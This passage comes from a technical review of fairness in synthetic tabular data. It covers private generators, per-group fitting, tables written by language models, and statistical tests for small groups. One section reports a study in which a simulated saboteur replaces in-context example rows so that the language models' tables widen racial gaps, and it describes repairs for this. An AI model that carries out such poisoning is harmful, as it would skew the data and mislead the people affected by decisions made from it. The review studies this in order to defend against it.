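The mismatch between fidelity and accuracy was much larger with MST. At ε = 1, white women had the most faithful records of the four groups, with a two-way distance of 7.19 compared with 16.32 for Black men. But white women also had the largest AUROC loss, at 10.35 points, compared with 9.95 for Black women, 8.03 for Black men and 7.93 for white men. Losses with MST therefore differed mainly by sex, whereas losses with AIM differed mainly by race.

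These losses are almost all approximation error. Without any noise, Black men lost 8.02 points and white women 10.36, virtually the same as at ε = 1. To choose its tree, MST measures every column on its own, calculates what each pair of columns would look like if they were independent, and gives priority to the pairs where this guess is furthest from the truth (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021, *Winning the NIST Contest*). With 12 columns, it keeps 11 pairs, and nothing in this procedure favours pairs that include income. If the tree connects income with sex only through a third column, a classifier trained on the table will learn a distorted version of that relation. This may be why women lose more, but Andrey and colleagues don't report which pairs MST kept.

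MST also shows the weakness in the definition of disparate impact. White and Black men lost almost exactly the same amount with MST, so by that definition it is fairer than AIM between these two groups, even though both lost far less with AIM.

AIM's results without noise are harder to interpret. Its distance for Black men was 8.60 at ε = 1, 8.22 at ε = 10, 11.04 at ε = 100 and 12.03 with no noise, so their records became less faithful as privacy weakened beyond ε = 10. With less noise, AIM is more likely to select large marginals, and it may then reach its limit on model size before it captures the relations that involve race. Alternatively, the fitting may not have finished, because Andrey and colleagues stopped it after 200 steps. Despite the larger distance, the AUROC loss for Black men was smaller without noise (1.34) than at ε = 1 (2.04).

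### One generator per group

If a shared generator tends to learn the majority's pattern, an obvious remedy is to fit a separate one to each group. Andrey and colleagues give an algorithm that does this with any private generator:

1. Count the members of each group and add Laplace noise of scale 1/(αε), where α is the fraction of the privacy budget set aside for counting. They use α = 0.01.
2. Turn the noisy counts into proportions, and use these to draw how many synthetic people each group will have.
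3. Fit a separate generator to each group's records, with the remaining budget of (1 − α)ε.
4. Generate the required number of people from each generator, label them with their group, and join the tables.

Every generator gets the full (1 − α)ε because each person belongs to exactly one group. Adding or removing one person's record affects only that group's generator, so the other generators' output contains no information about that person. Counting uses the other αε, for a total of ε.

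For large groups, the noise in the counts is relatively small. At ε = 1, it has a scale of 100 people, about 0.6% of a group of 17,000.

Separate generators reduce approximation error because each group can have its own structure. Even MST can then represent relations that hold for Black men but not for white men, since it uses a different tree for each group. However, separate generators increase estimation error. If a relation is the same in every group, a shared generator measures it once using all the records, while separate generators measure it four times, and in a small group the same amount of noise is added to much smaller counts.

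In the controlled experiment, using separate generators usually worked well when there was little or no noise. The groups were more equal, and the extra gap that AIM had in the double-disadvantage setting disappeared, which supports the idea that a shared structure caused it. With strong privacy, separate generators were less faithful overall and put the smaller group at a clear disadvantage.

The census results were more mixed. This table gives the AUROC losses of men with one shared generator and with one per group.

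| Generator | White men, shared | White men, separate | Black men, shared | Black men, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 2.04 | 2.55 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| AIM, ε = 100 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 2.23 | 2.21 | 2.50 | 3.84 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 100 | 1.53 | 0.85 | 2.18 | 3.41 |
| GreedyBayes, two parents | 3.85 | 3.70 | 4.77 | 6.33 |
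| GreedyBayes, four parents | 3.06 | 1.37 | 4.02 | 1.94 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.93 | 7.33 | 8.03 | 16.67 |
| MST, no noise | 7.94 | 7.29 | 8.02 | 16.17 |

With AIM at ε = 10 and ε = 100, separate generators reduced the loss for all four groups. Black women gained most, and at ε = 100 their loss fell from 1.40 points to 0.49, the smallest of any group. At ε = 1, separate generators increased the loss for both Black groups, from 1.91 to 2.71 for Black women.

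With MST, using separate generators doubled Black men's loss to 16.67 points and raised white women's from 10.35 to 12.79. Privacy noise was not the cause, because Black men still lost 16.17 points without it. Yet the separate generators made Black men's records far more faithful, reducing their two-way distance from 16.04 to 6.91 without noise. A publisher who checked only this measure would have concluded that the remedy worked very well.

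Andrey and colleagues suspect that the separate models miss some information that matters for predicting income and that a shared model captures better. One possible explanation is that with a shared tree, the synthetic Black men mostly follow the general pattern, so the classifier applies the same rules to them as to everyone else. With separate trees, the classifier can learn a distinct pattern for Black men. If their tree connects income only weakly to other variables, the classifier learns that education and occupation are weak predictors of a Black man's income, whereas it would have learned that they are stronger predictors from data on 17,000 real Black men.

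More flexible generators seem to benefit more from being fitted separately to each group. Separate fitting cut every group's loss by well over a third for GreedyBayes with four parents, but increased the loss for both Black groups with two parents. PrivBayes doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since fitting it separately gave worse results for Black men even at ε = 100. This might be because PrivBayes normally uses simpler networks when it has fewer records.

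The separate generators also helped to show why the synthetic records for Black men were so inaccurate. Without noise, AIM's distance for Black men was 12.03 with a shared model and 2.98 with their own, although both models were trained on the same Black men's records. Most of the distortion therefore came from using one model for everyone, not from the number of records. The census results don't show how much of it arose because the model was too simple to capture the pattern in Black men's data and how much because the marginals were poorly chosen.

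### Sharing some measurements and not others

A compromise would be to measure most relations for everyone together and only the important ones separately by group. Andrey and colleagues make a similar suggestion, to use the whole dataset's statistical power, but they did not test it.

Existing generators already let users prioritize particular combinations of columns. MST accepts a list of column pairs that it must measure and builds the rest of its tree around them. An earlier version won a 2018 NIST contest whose scoring included the pay gap between men and women in each city, so McKenna and colleagues always measured sex, city and wage together and gave that table several times the weight of the others. A publisher worried about Black workers could require race, education and income to be measured together in the same way. With AIM, the user could give more weight to tables that include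 race. Andrey and colleagues instead asked for all combinations of up to three columns. Either change would reduce accuracy somewhat elsewhere, because the privacy budget is fixed.

This would also avoid a side effect of splitting the data. MST merges rare categories whose noisy count is below three times the standard deviation of the noise, then spreads their members evenly over the merged categories. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 35, so the cutoff is 105. An occupation that employs 0.5% of each group has about 950 white men and 85 Black men, so a separate generator would probably keep it for white men and merge it for Black men. The published distances fit this. With separate MST generators, the average single-column distance for Black men was 6.90 at ε = 1 and 0.81 at ε = 100, while for white men it was already 0.90 at ε = 1.

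### Which generators and which groups

Andrey and colleagues used only marginal-based generators in both experiments so that they could work out in advance which patterns each one could represent. This is hard to do for a GAN or a diffusion model, which contains no explicit list of the relations it has captured. The researchers expect the two kinds of error to matter in those models too, but to be harder to tell apart. Alattal and colleagues compared deep generators with a Bayesian network on health records, but they did not vary the size or complexity of the groups, so their results don't separate the causes. In October 2026, Bi and colleagues still listed evaluating subgroup fidelity as an open question for every family of deep generator they reviewed.

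The data are also entirely categorical, and the attributes in the controlled experiment are yes-or-no. Real tables often contain numbers such as income or blood pressure, which a marginal-based generator has to sort into bins. These experiments can't detect whether the choice of bins favours the majority, as it could if most Black workers' wages fell into two wide bins at the bottom.

The census experiment covers one prediction task and two racial groups. It does not treat Asian or Native American people as separate groups, or define groups by age or disability. Separate generators would probably work much worse for a group of a few hundred people than they did for the 17,000 Black men. The counting step would also need changing, because at ε = 1 with α = 0.01, the noise would make the count of a 100-person group negative about 18% of the time, and the published algorithm has no rule for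 negative counts. Setting aside a tenth of the privacy budget for counting would make this very unlikely, but it would leave each generator with a tenth less budget.

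## Tables written by language models

When a group has few real rows, a language model supplements them with knowledge from its training text. This can help the group or introduce stereotypes about it, and researchers have found signs of both.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

GReaT, the standard example of fine-tuning, retrains a language model on table rows written as sentences. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user can set the values of any columns and let the model fill in the others. To get more rows for Black women over 80, for example, the user supplies the race, sex and age, and the model completes each row.

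Prompting generates tables without changing the model. The user includes some real rows in the prompt, usually a few dozen, and asks for more of the same kind. CLLM does this, then discards generated rows that look unreliable.

In both methods, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes each probability *p* to

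$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a column has two possible values, and the model gives the rare one a probability of 1%. At temperature *T* = 1, the rare value appears in 1% of rows. At 0.9 it appears in 0.6%, and at 0.5 in only 0.01%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With top-p at 0.95, the rare value would never appear. A user who lowers either setting to get tidier rows can cause mode dropping without changing the model.

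### How closely the output follows the examples

In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the example rows influence the output of four open models: Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. They generated 5,000 rows per setting, two per request, and changed the example rows every ten requests.

One experiment on the Adult dataset increased the fraction of examples with race set to "Black" and measured the proportion of Black people in the output. With 80 examples, that proportion rose roughly linearly for all four models. With 20 examples, it stayed closer to what each model produced with no examples. The slope increased with the number of examples in every model.

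A simplified version of their framework describes this as a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{output}}\approx(1-\alpha_k)\,p_{\text{prior}}+\alpha_k\,p_{\text{examples}}.$$

Here *p*ₚᵣᵢₒᵣ is the group's share when the model sees no examples, and α*ₖ* is the weight that *k* examples carry. If 12% of the people a model generates without examples are Black, and 30% of the people in the examples are Black, then Black people make up 21% of the output at a weight of 0.5 and about 28% at 0.9.

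The models also picked up patterns that hold in only one group. When the researchers raised the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept the men's at half, the share in the output rose among women and changed little among men. With the smaller models, the men's share also rose somewhat. In another test, the examples gave high incomes more often to Black women and white men, and less often to white women and Black men. Granite-8B reproduced this pattern, which a check of sex or race alone would miss.

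This may help small groups, since MST often can't represent relations of this kind, but a model that copies its examples faithfully also copies their chance patterns. If a group makes up 5% of the population, 80 examples contain about four of its members. If a quarter of the group has a high income, there is a 32% chance that none of those four does.

### Classifiers trained on skewed tables

Recasens and colleagues plot the slopes without printing their values, but some can be calculated from the results of another of their experiments. In it, a simulated saboteur who contributes to a shared pool of examples replaces 30% or 60% of the 80 rows with invented ones. For COMPAS, the invented rows describe Black defendants who reoffended and have ordinary-looking criminal records.

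The researchers trained random forests on the resulting tables and tested them on real defendants. The gaps below are the percentage-point differences between Black and other defendants in how often the table records reoffending or the classifier predicts it. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. Each cell gives results with 0%, 30% and 60% of the examples replaced.

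| Model | Gap in the synthetic table | Gap in predictions for real people | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 13, 25, 33 | 12, 32, 29 | 0.59, 0.56, 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 19, 38, 43 | 5, 27, 35 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14, 25, 41 | 23, 27, 43 | 0.54, 0.53, 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 51, 72, 85 | 34, 43, 57 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 |

A classifier trained on real data had a gap of 13 points and a macro F1 of 0.62. For every ten percentage points of examples that the saboteur replaced, the gap in the synthetic table widened by 3.3 points with Granite, 4.0 with Mistral, 4.5 with Mixtral and 5.7 with Qwen. Macro F1 hardly changed, so someone who checked only overall performance would have missed the widening gap.

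Qwen's result without sabotage is at least as worrying. In random sets of 80 real COMPAS rows, the racial gap in reoffending centres on about 12 points, but the table Qwen generated from such rows had a gap of 51 points. Qwen, the largest of the four models, exaggerated the link between race and reoffending far more than the others.

On a diabetes dataset, sabotage made the classifiers look fairer. The protected group was people aged 21 to 30, and the invented rows described young people with diabetes. Predictions from classifiers trained on real data had a gap of 29 points between this group and everyone else. Replacing 60% of the examples with invented rows narrowed the gap for all four language models, for example from 37 points to 19 with Qwen, because the classifiers predicted diabetes more often for young people. The study reports overall scores and gaps between groups but not accuracy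 for each group, so the accuracy lost within each group is unknown.

Generators such as CTGAN and TVAE perform poorly with only 80 rows. On Adult, classifiers trained on their output, or on that of a diffusion model or a normalising flow, had a macro F1 of 0.45 to 0.57. Classifiers trained on the language models' tables scored 0.64 to 0.74 without sabotage, and real data gave 0.85. Part of that lead may come from memorisation, since Adult is one of the most widely used public datasets and the prompt asked the model to use its "knowledge of adult income data". On COMPAS, CTGAN scored 0.58, higher than three of the four language models. On a thyroid dataset, the diffusion model scored 0.58, higher than all four.

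The researchers also tried to repair the examples before using them. The most consistent method removed rows one at a time until the gap in the examples was within two points. With 30% of the COMPAS examples replaced, this cut the gap in predictions from 32 points to 12 for Granite, but only from 43 to 36 for Qwen. Removing the same number of rows at random also cut Granite's gap to 16 points, so some of the benefit probably came from giving the model fewer examples.

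For Qwen, adding an instruction to balance the outcomes across groups narrowed the gap the most, to five points. But macro F1 fell to 0.39, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for the other repairs. A classifier that always predicts the same outcome scores 0.33 when two outcomes are equally common, so Qwen's table had become nearly useless for everyone, another case of levelling down.

### A group that makes up 1% of the population

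The chance that a random set of 80 examples contains nobody from a 1% group is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. With 20 examples it is 82%. A user would need about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group.

If the set has no members of the group, the weighted average reduces to (1 − α*ₖ*) *p*ₚᵣᵢₒᵣ. The model can still produce members, but their number and characteristics come from its training text. There is a 36% chance that the set has exactly one member. The group's share of the examples is then 1.25%, close to its true share, but the examples describe only one person from the group. The remaining 19% of sets have two or more members, which makes the group's share at least 2.5 times its true value.

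How much this matters depends on whether the user has more than 80 real rows. A small clinic that uses all its records as examples is limited to what they contain. An agency with a large table can draw a new set for every few requests, much as Recasens and colleagues did. They used 250 sets for 5,000 rows, and about 138 of those sets would include someone from a 1% group if the sets were random. If the straight-line relation held at such small shares, the errors would average out and only the influence of the training text would remain. It may not hold, because a line fitted over large changes in a group's share is weak evidence of how a model treats one unusual row in 80.

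The alternative is to ask for the group directly and use only its members as examples.

### Extra patients from GPT-4 Turbo

In *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data*, Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues (2024) used GPT4-Turbo to generate rows for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. They added these to the real rows, as other researchers did with rows from Bayesian networks and GANs, so they still trained the classifier on all the real training data.

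The records came from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, and from two cohorts of the Framingham Heart Study, which follows people for decades. For MIMIC-IV, the classifier predicted hospital admission, a critical event (intensive care or death) and a return to the emergency department within three days. For Framingham, it predicted coronary heart disease, cardiovascular disease and heart failure.

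Each experiment used 100 real patients from one minority group and 1,000 white patients. The prompt for GPT-4 Turbo named the minority group and included 20 of its patients as examples, with at least one positive for each outcome. A generic version of the prompt named no group and used examples drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researchers trained logistic regressions on the combined data and repeated the process 25 times with different training samples.

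They compared this with adding nothing and with three standard methods: giving the minority rows more weight, training a separate model for each group, and SMOTE, which creates new rows by interpolating between similar real ones. The table gives AUROCs for the minority group on real test patients.

| Dataset and outcome | Group | No extra rows | Best standard method | GPT-4 Turbo, group named | GPT-4 Turbo, generic |
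|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, return in three days | Asian | 0.568 | 0.562 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| | Black | 0.625 | 0.613 | 0.651 | 0.643 |
| | Hispanic | 0.586 | 0.584 | 0.608 | 0.610 |
| Framingham, coronary heart disease | Asian | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.687 | 0.640 |
| | Black | 0.603 | 0.596 | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| | Hispanic | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Framingham, cardiovascular disease | Asian | 0.729 | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
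| | Black | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.643 |
| | Hispanic | 0.687 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.738 |
| Framingham, heart failure | Black | 0.653 | 0.678 | 0.616 | 0.639 |
| | Hispanic | 0.814 | 0.816 | 0.869 | 0.883 |

Counting the other two MIMIC-IV outcomes, a GPT-4 Turbo version came first in 13 of 17 cases. The extra rows improved predictions for Hispanic participants in Framingham on every outcome, by up to 0.11, but worsened them for Black participants on every outcome, whichever prompt the researchers used.

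The large Framingham effects are based on very few people. The two cohorts include 111 Asian, 170 Black and 215 Hispanic participants, so at most 11, 70 and 115 remain for testing after 100 of each are used for training. At the published disease rates, about one of the 11 Asian participants would have coronary heart disease, so the AUROC depends on where the classifier ranks a single person. The Black and Hispanic test groups would have about seven and nine cases. Repeating the experiment 25 times averages out differences between splits, but every repeat draws on the same participants.

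The gains on MIMIC-IV are much smaller but more reliable, because each group has thousands of test patients. The best GPT-4 Turbo version beat the classifier trained without extra rows in all nine cases, but by less than 0.01 in seven of them. The two clear gains, of about 0.025, were for Black and Hispanic patients returning within three days, an outcome the classifier predicts badly in any case. The results were less favourable on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when an outcome is rare. A GPT-4 Turbo version came first on this measure in only nine of the 17 cases, and both versions slightly worsened predictions of critical events for Asian and Hispanic patients.

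Naming the group in the prompt made little difference. The generic prompt did better in seven of the 13 cases that GPT-4 Turbo won, although most of its examples would have been white patients. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from having more rows rather than from information the model adds about Asian, Black or Hispanic patients. For Black participants in Framingham, naming the group gave worse results than the generic prompt on all three outcomes.

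The generated rows fit this explanation. Smolyak and colleagues trained a random forest to tell Black from white patients in MIMIC-IV, and Hispanic from white participants in Framingham. On average, it placed the generated rows between the two groups. The generated blood pressures of Black patients in MIMIC-IV also clustered around the average. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) likewise reports that earlier language-model methods for adding rows with rare outcomes produce too little variety.

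The researchers set the temperature to 0.9. Below 0.5 the model kept generating the same patient, and above 1.2 it broke the required format and generated some implausible people. By the formula above, a temperature of 0.9 makes rare values somewhat less common.

### Newer models

Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which are newer than GPT-4 Turbo but also no longer current. They asked each model to write answers to a US health survey for adults in Colorado and Mississippi, and gave it no example rows. The answers therefore directly reflect the model's prior, or what it learned in training. A prompted model has only this prior to draw on for a group missing from its examples.

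Error in each column was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled here from 0 to 1. Both models reproduced sex almost perfectly and race fairly closely (0.011 to 0.039). Health insurance had the largest error, at 0.086 to 0.178. Both models generated far too few people without insurance, a minority that matters a great deal in health research.

The researchers then used iterative proportional fitting to reweight the rows until age, race, sex, income and education matched census totals for each neighbourhood. The error in insurance remained large, at 0.073 to 0.121, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for real survey rows. Reweighting adjusted the shares of the demographic groups but did not correct what the rows recorded about them. With Gemini, even race stayed off target (0.021 and 0.027, compared with 0.001), although it was a fitted column. One possible reason is that Gemini wrote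 no rows for some small racial category, which reweighting cannot add.

*Team, Then Trim* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its system uses one language model to assign roles to several others, which build the table together. The researchers removed a whole subgroup from the training rows of a diabetes dataset, generated new rows and trained classifiers on them. The classifiers performed strongly on the missing subgroup, and in a two-dimensional plot the generated rows mixed closely with real rows from that subgroup. This suggests that general medical knowledge can sometimes make up for missing patient data. However, diabetes is a favourable case because its link to blood sugar and weight is well known.

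Neither study compared classifiers trained on synthetic records of a small ethnic group with classifiers trained on real records, so the effect of newer models on subgroup loss remains largely unmeasured.

### Two of seven

Zhang and colleagues audited seven representative papers on generating tables with language models. Two of them, UDF-MIX and FairCauseSyn, evaluated fairness, and both present methods for making synthetic data fairer. The other five cover general-purpose generation and did not evaluate fairness. Zhang and colleagues stress that these counts are not an estimate for the whole field.

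A fairness evaluation may not reveal a drop in performance for a subgroup. *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) introduces UDF-MIX, which adjusts tables from GReaT so that income and education depend less on race and gender. One of the paper's fairness measures is the mutual information between a person's group and the classifier's prediction. This is zero if the classifier makes the same prediction for everyone, even if that prediction is wrong for many people.

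No paper fully evaluated diversity, meaning how much of the real variety a table covers, and only one evaluated it in part. Zhang and colleagues consider this gap especially important for language models, because training and the usual sampling methods both favour common patterns over rare combinations. They also warn that covering more of that variety can increase disparities if the added minority rows are less faithful than the rest.

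## How to test a model on small groups

Few studies of synthetic tables measure everything needed to find a subgroup loss and explain it. The researchers who used the Mexican records never counted the synthetic patients in each group, and those who counted patients in the Boston records trained no classifier. A complete evaluation uses only standard methods, but for a small group it takes more real people than many test sets contain. In order, the researcher should:

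1. Choose the groups, the performance measure and the largest acceptable loss before generating anything.
2. Set aside real test records that include members of every group.
3. Fit the generator to the remaining records several times with different random seeds, and sample one table from each fit.
4. Compare each group's share of the synthetic tables with its real share, using a measure such as log disparity.
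5. Compare the group's synthetic records with its real ones.
6. Train the same kind of classifier on the real training records and on each synthetic table, score them all on the same real test records, and calculate the subgroup losses.
7. If a group has a loss, restore its real share in the synthetic table, retrain, and see whether the loss remains.
8. Report an interval for every group and correct for the number of groups.

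### Groups chosen in advance

A researcher who picks the worst-served group from the results and then tests it on the same records will exaggerate the evidence that the group is badly served. Bi and colleagues call this selection bias. Suppose a researcher checks 100 groups of 200 test people each, and the generator harms none of them. With the paired test described below, each group's measured loss would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the worst of the 100 would typically seem to lose about 5.6 points. The researcher could look for badly served groups in one half of the test records and test them on the other half, but Bi and colleagues warn that rare groups may be missing from one part of a split.

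Estimates for broad groups are more reliable but hide differences within those groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) tests prediction sets, which are lists of plausible answers that should contain the true one a fixed fraction of the time. It reports a gap in this rate of 2.7 points between three education levels, 5.0 between four racial groups and 13.5 between the 12 combinations of the two. However, the lowest and highest rates it gives for the 12 combinations are only five points apart, which does not fit a gap of 13.5. Some of the increase would also occur by chance. Smaller groups have larger standard errors, and even if the true rate were the same in every group, the highest and lowest of 12 estimates would typically differ by 3.3 standard errors, compared with 2.1 for four estimates.

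Researchers can reasonably set a minimum group size, such as the 25 members that Ganev and colleagues required, if they choose it beforehand and still list smaller groups as untested.

### Records that the generator has never seen

Checking synthetic rows against the generator's own training rows can miss errors. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) demonstrates this for methods that add rows with a rare outcome, such as SMOTE. The usual check accepts a synthetic row if the nearest real row has the rare outcome. But SMOTE places each new row between two real rows that have the outcome, and one of those two is often the nearest, so an invalid row can pass.

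Hassanat and colleagues instead split the real rows in half, generated rows from one half and looked for each generated row's nearest neighbours in the other. On three medical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of 91 methods passed the usual check, but none passed the split check. A method their group had developed earlier passed the usual check perfectly, but in the split check up to 88% of its rows were closest to people without the outcome.

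The failure rate for synthetic rows is hard to interpret without the rate for real rows. Real rows with the rare outcome also failed the split check 18–84% of the time, depending on the dataset, because people with and without the outcome often have similar records. Tests of group fidelity need a real baseline too. A researcher should measure how far a group's synthetic records are from its held-out real members, and how far its real training records are from those same members. The generator's error is the amount by which the first distance exceeds the second.

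A single distance measure also can't show whether synthetic rows are unrealistic or lack variety. Bi and colleagues recommend measuring both precision (whether the synthetic rows resemble real ones) and recall (how much of the real variety they cover) for each group. A generator that kept producing the same plausible patient would have high precision but low recall.

### What 200 people can show

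Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and the test set has 20,000 rows, so 200 of them belong to the group. If a classifier is right for 160 of the 200, the 95% interval around its accuracy is

$$0.80\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}}=0.80\pm0.055 .$$

The true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%.

This simple formula, the Wald interval, works poorly for very small groups. If a classifier is right for eight people out of ten, the formula gives a range of 55% to 105% for its accuracy. Wilson's interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for accuracy, gives 49% to 94%. In the simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 95.6% of the time for groups of 200 and 91.4% of the time for groups of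 ten.

AUROC is harder to measure precisely when the outcome is rare. If ten of the 200 people have the outcome and the AUROC is 0.80, the usual approximation gives an interval of about ±0.17. The 2026 clinical study calculates its AUROC intervals by bootstrapping. It redraws the group's members with replacement 1,000 times, recalculates the AUROC each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

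Detecting a loss takes many more people than describing one classifier. Suppose the real-trained model is right for 80% of the group and the synthetic-trained model for 77%. If each model is tested on separate people, the number of group members per model is

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{0.80\times0.20+0.77\times0.23}{0.03^2}\approx2{,}900 .$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Testing the two models takes about 5,900 group members in total, so if the group makes up 1% of the data, the test set must have nearly 590,000 rows.

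### Testing both models on the same people

Much of the noise in that comparison comes from who happens to be in each test set. Some people are easy for both models to classify and others are hard for both. Testing both models on the same people removes this noise, because only the people on whom the models differ affect the comparison. In an invented example, the 200 group members divide like this:

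| | Synthetic-trained model right | Synthetic-trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-trained model right | 145 | 15 |
| Real-trained model wrong | 5 | 35 |

In a subgroup of 200 people, the real-trained model is right for 160 and the synthetic-trained model for 150, a loss of five points. The models differ on 20 people, with the real-trained model right for 15 and the synthetic-trained model for 5. If the models were equally good, each of those 20 people would be equally likely to favour either one. Under that assumption, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a 4.1% chance of a split at least this uneven. A test that wrongly treated the two scores as coming from separate people would give a p-value of 0.23, and a researcher would probably dismiss the loss as chance.

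If the models differ on a fraction *d* of the group and the loss is *L*, the standard error of the loss and the number of people needed are

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{d-L^2}{n}},\qquad n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-L^2}{L^2}.$$

In the example, the interval around the five-point loss runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points. Under the formula, detecting a three-point loss takes about 860 group members if the models differ on 10% of people, instead of 2,900 per model, and about 1,740 if they differ on 20%. A small pilot to estimate *d* is therefore worthwhile.

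With 200 people and *d* at 10%, the test would miss a three-point loss about three times in four, so finding no significant loss is weak evidence that a synthetic table is safe. To show that the loss is below three points, a publisher needs the whole interval to lie below three. If the true loss is zero, that takes about 870 people, nearly the same number as detecting a three-point loss.

Cross-validation lets a publisher test on every member of a small group. Suppose a publisher has 100,000 records, 1,000 of them from the group. Setting aside a fifth of the records for testing would leave only 200 group members to test on. The publisher can instead split the records into five parts and, for each part in turn, fit the generator to the other four and test on that part. All 1,000 members are then tested once, on models trained without their records. This takes five times the computing, and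 the confidence intervals are only approximate because the five training sets overlap. It also tests the method rather than the exact table that the publisher later releases.

### Different seeds and many groups

The interval from the paired test accounts for chance in who was in the test set, but not for differences between runs of the generator. Another run could produce a better or worse table. If ten tables from ten seeds give subgroup losses with a mean of four points and a standard deviation of three, the average loss is known to within about two points either way, which is useful to a researcher comparing generators. But someone who receives one of the tables could face a loss of anywhere from about −2 to 10 points, so the standard deviation is worth reporting too.

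Scoring ten synthetic-trained models on the same 200 people still gives a test sample of 200, not 2,000. A safe approach is to average each person's results over the ten models before comparing them with the real-trained model's, or to bootstrap people and synthetic tables together. The real-trained model also needs to be trained with several seeds, because one lucky run would make every synthetic table look worse.

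If you test many groups, some will seem to lose accuracy by chance. The 2026 clinical study uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 groups the threshold becomes 0.25%, so the loss in the example, with a p-value of 4.1%, is no longer significant. Detecting a three-point loss at that threshold takes about 1,640 group members instead of 860. Bhanot and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict.

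The clinical study compares each group with everyone else, which tests for a fairness gap and not for a subgroup loss.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* suggests shrinkage as one remedy for unreliable results in very small groups. Shrinkage pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls small groups the most. This reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real loss in performance in the groups the evaluation is meant to protect. It would be safer to report both the shrunk and unshrunk estimates.

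### Wrong share or unrealistic records?

If a group has a loss, the next step is to find out whether the synthetic table has too few of its members or gets their attributes wrong. Suppose the real training table has 100,000 rows with 1,000 group members, and the synthetic table has the same length but only 300 members. The researcher can restore the share in two ways:

- Weighting gives each of the 300 rows a weight of 1% ÷ 0.3%, or about 3.3, when training the classifier.
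- Conditional sampling asks the generator for more members until the table has 1,000. If the generator can't produce a group on request, the researcher can generate rows and keep only those that belong to it, which here takes about 333,000 rows.

Conditional sampling is usually better because it adds new rows, while weighting only makes the same 300 rows count for more. Neither works if the generator has dropped the group completely.

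It also helps to run the reverse experiment, in which the researcher removes group members from the real table until it has the synthetic table's share. These invented results show how the comparison works:

| Training table | Group members | Accuracy for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1,000 | 80% |
| Real, with members removed | 300 | 78% |
| Synthetic | 300 | 74% |
| Synthetic, with share restored | 1,000 | 76% |

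The total loss is six points. Restoring the group's share recovers two points, and cutting the real table to the same share loses two, so the two experiments agree. The other four points come from unrealistic records. More rows of the same kind won't remove that part of the loss, but a different generator might. The two estimates won't always match this closely, and each comparison needs the same intervals and repeated seeds as the original loss.

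A generator could produce the right number of Black patients but too few who died. Researchers should therefore do two runs, first adjusting the group's overall share to match the real data, then adjusting its share within each outcome. If only the second run removes the performance loss, the generator probably got the group's outcome rate wrong and the other relationships in the data roughly right.

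Hassanat and colleagues prove a similar split for synthetic rows with a rare outcome. Let π₁ be the outcome's real share, *w* the amount of synthetic data added, *f*₁ the real distribution of people with the outcome and *g* the synthetic one. Adding the rows shifts the log-odds that a well-calibrated classifier gives a person with attributes *x* by

$$\delta(x)=\log\!\Big(1+\frac{w}{\pi_1}\frac{g(x)}{f_1(x)}\Big)=\log\frac{\pi_1+w}{\pi_1}+r(x).$$

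The first term on the right is the same for everyone and has the same effect as a class weight or a different cutoff. The second, *r*(*x*), varies from person to person and is zero everywhere only if the synthetic rows have exactly the real distribution. In experiments on datasets where people with and without the outcome look alike, 86% of the models trained with added rows remained worse calibrated than the baseline, even after the best possible constant correction. The theorem concerns rare outcomes rather than demographic groups, but it supports the same conclusion, that any loss remaining after the shares are right comes from the records themselves.

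### Synthetic test records: 3S Testing

Many researchers will never have 860 real test people from a small group. van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), propose generating them. Their method, 3S Testing, evaluates a finished classifier as follows:

1. Train a conditional generator, CTGAN in their experiments, on the real test records.
2. Generate as many rows for every group as the largest group has in the test set.
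3. Score the classifier on the synthetic rows of each group.

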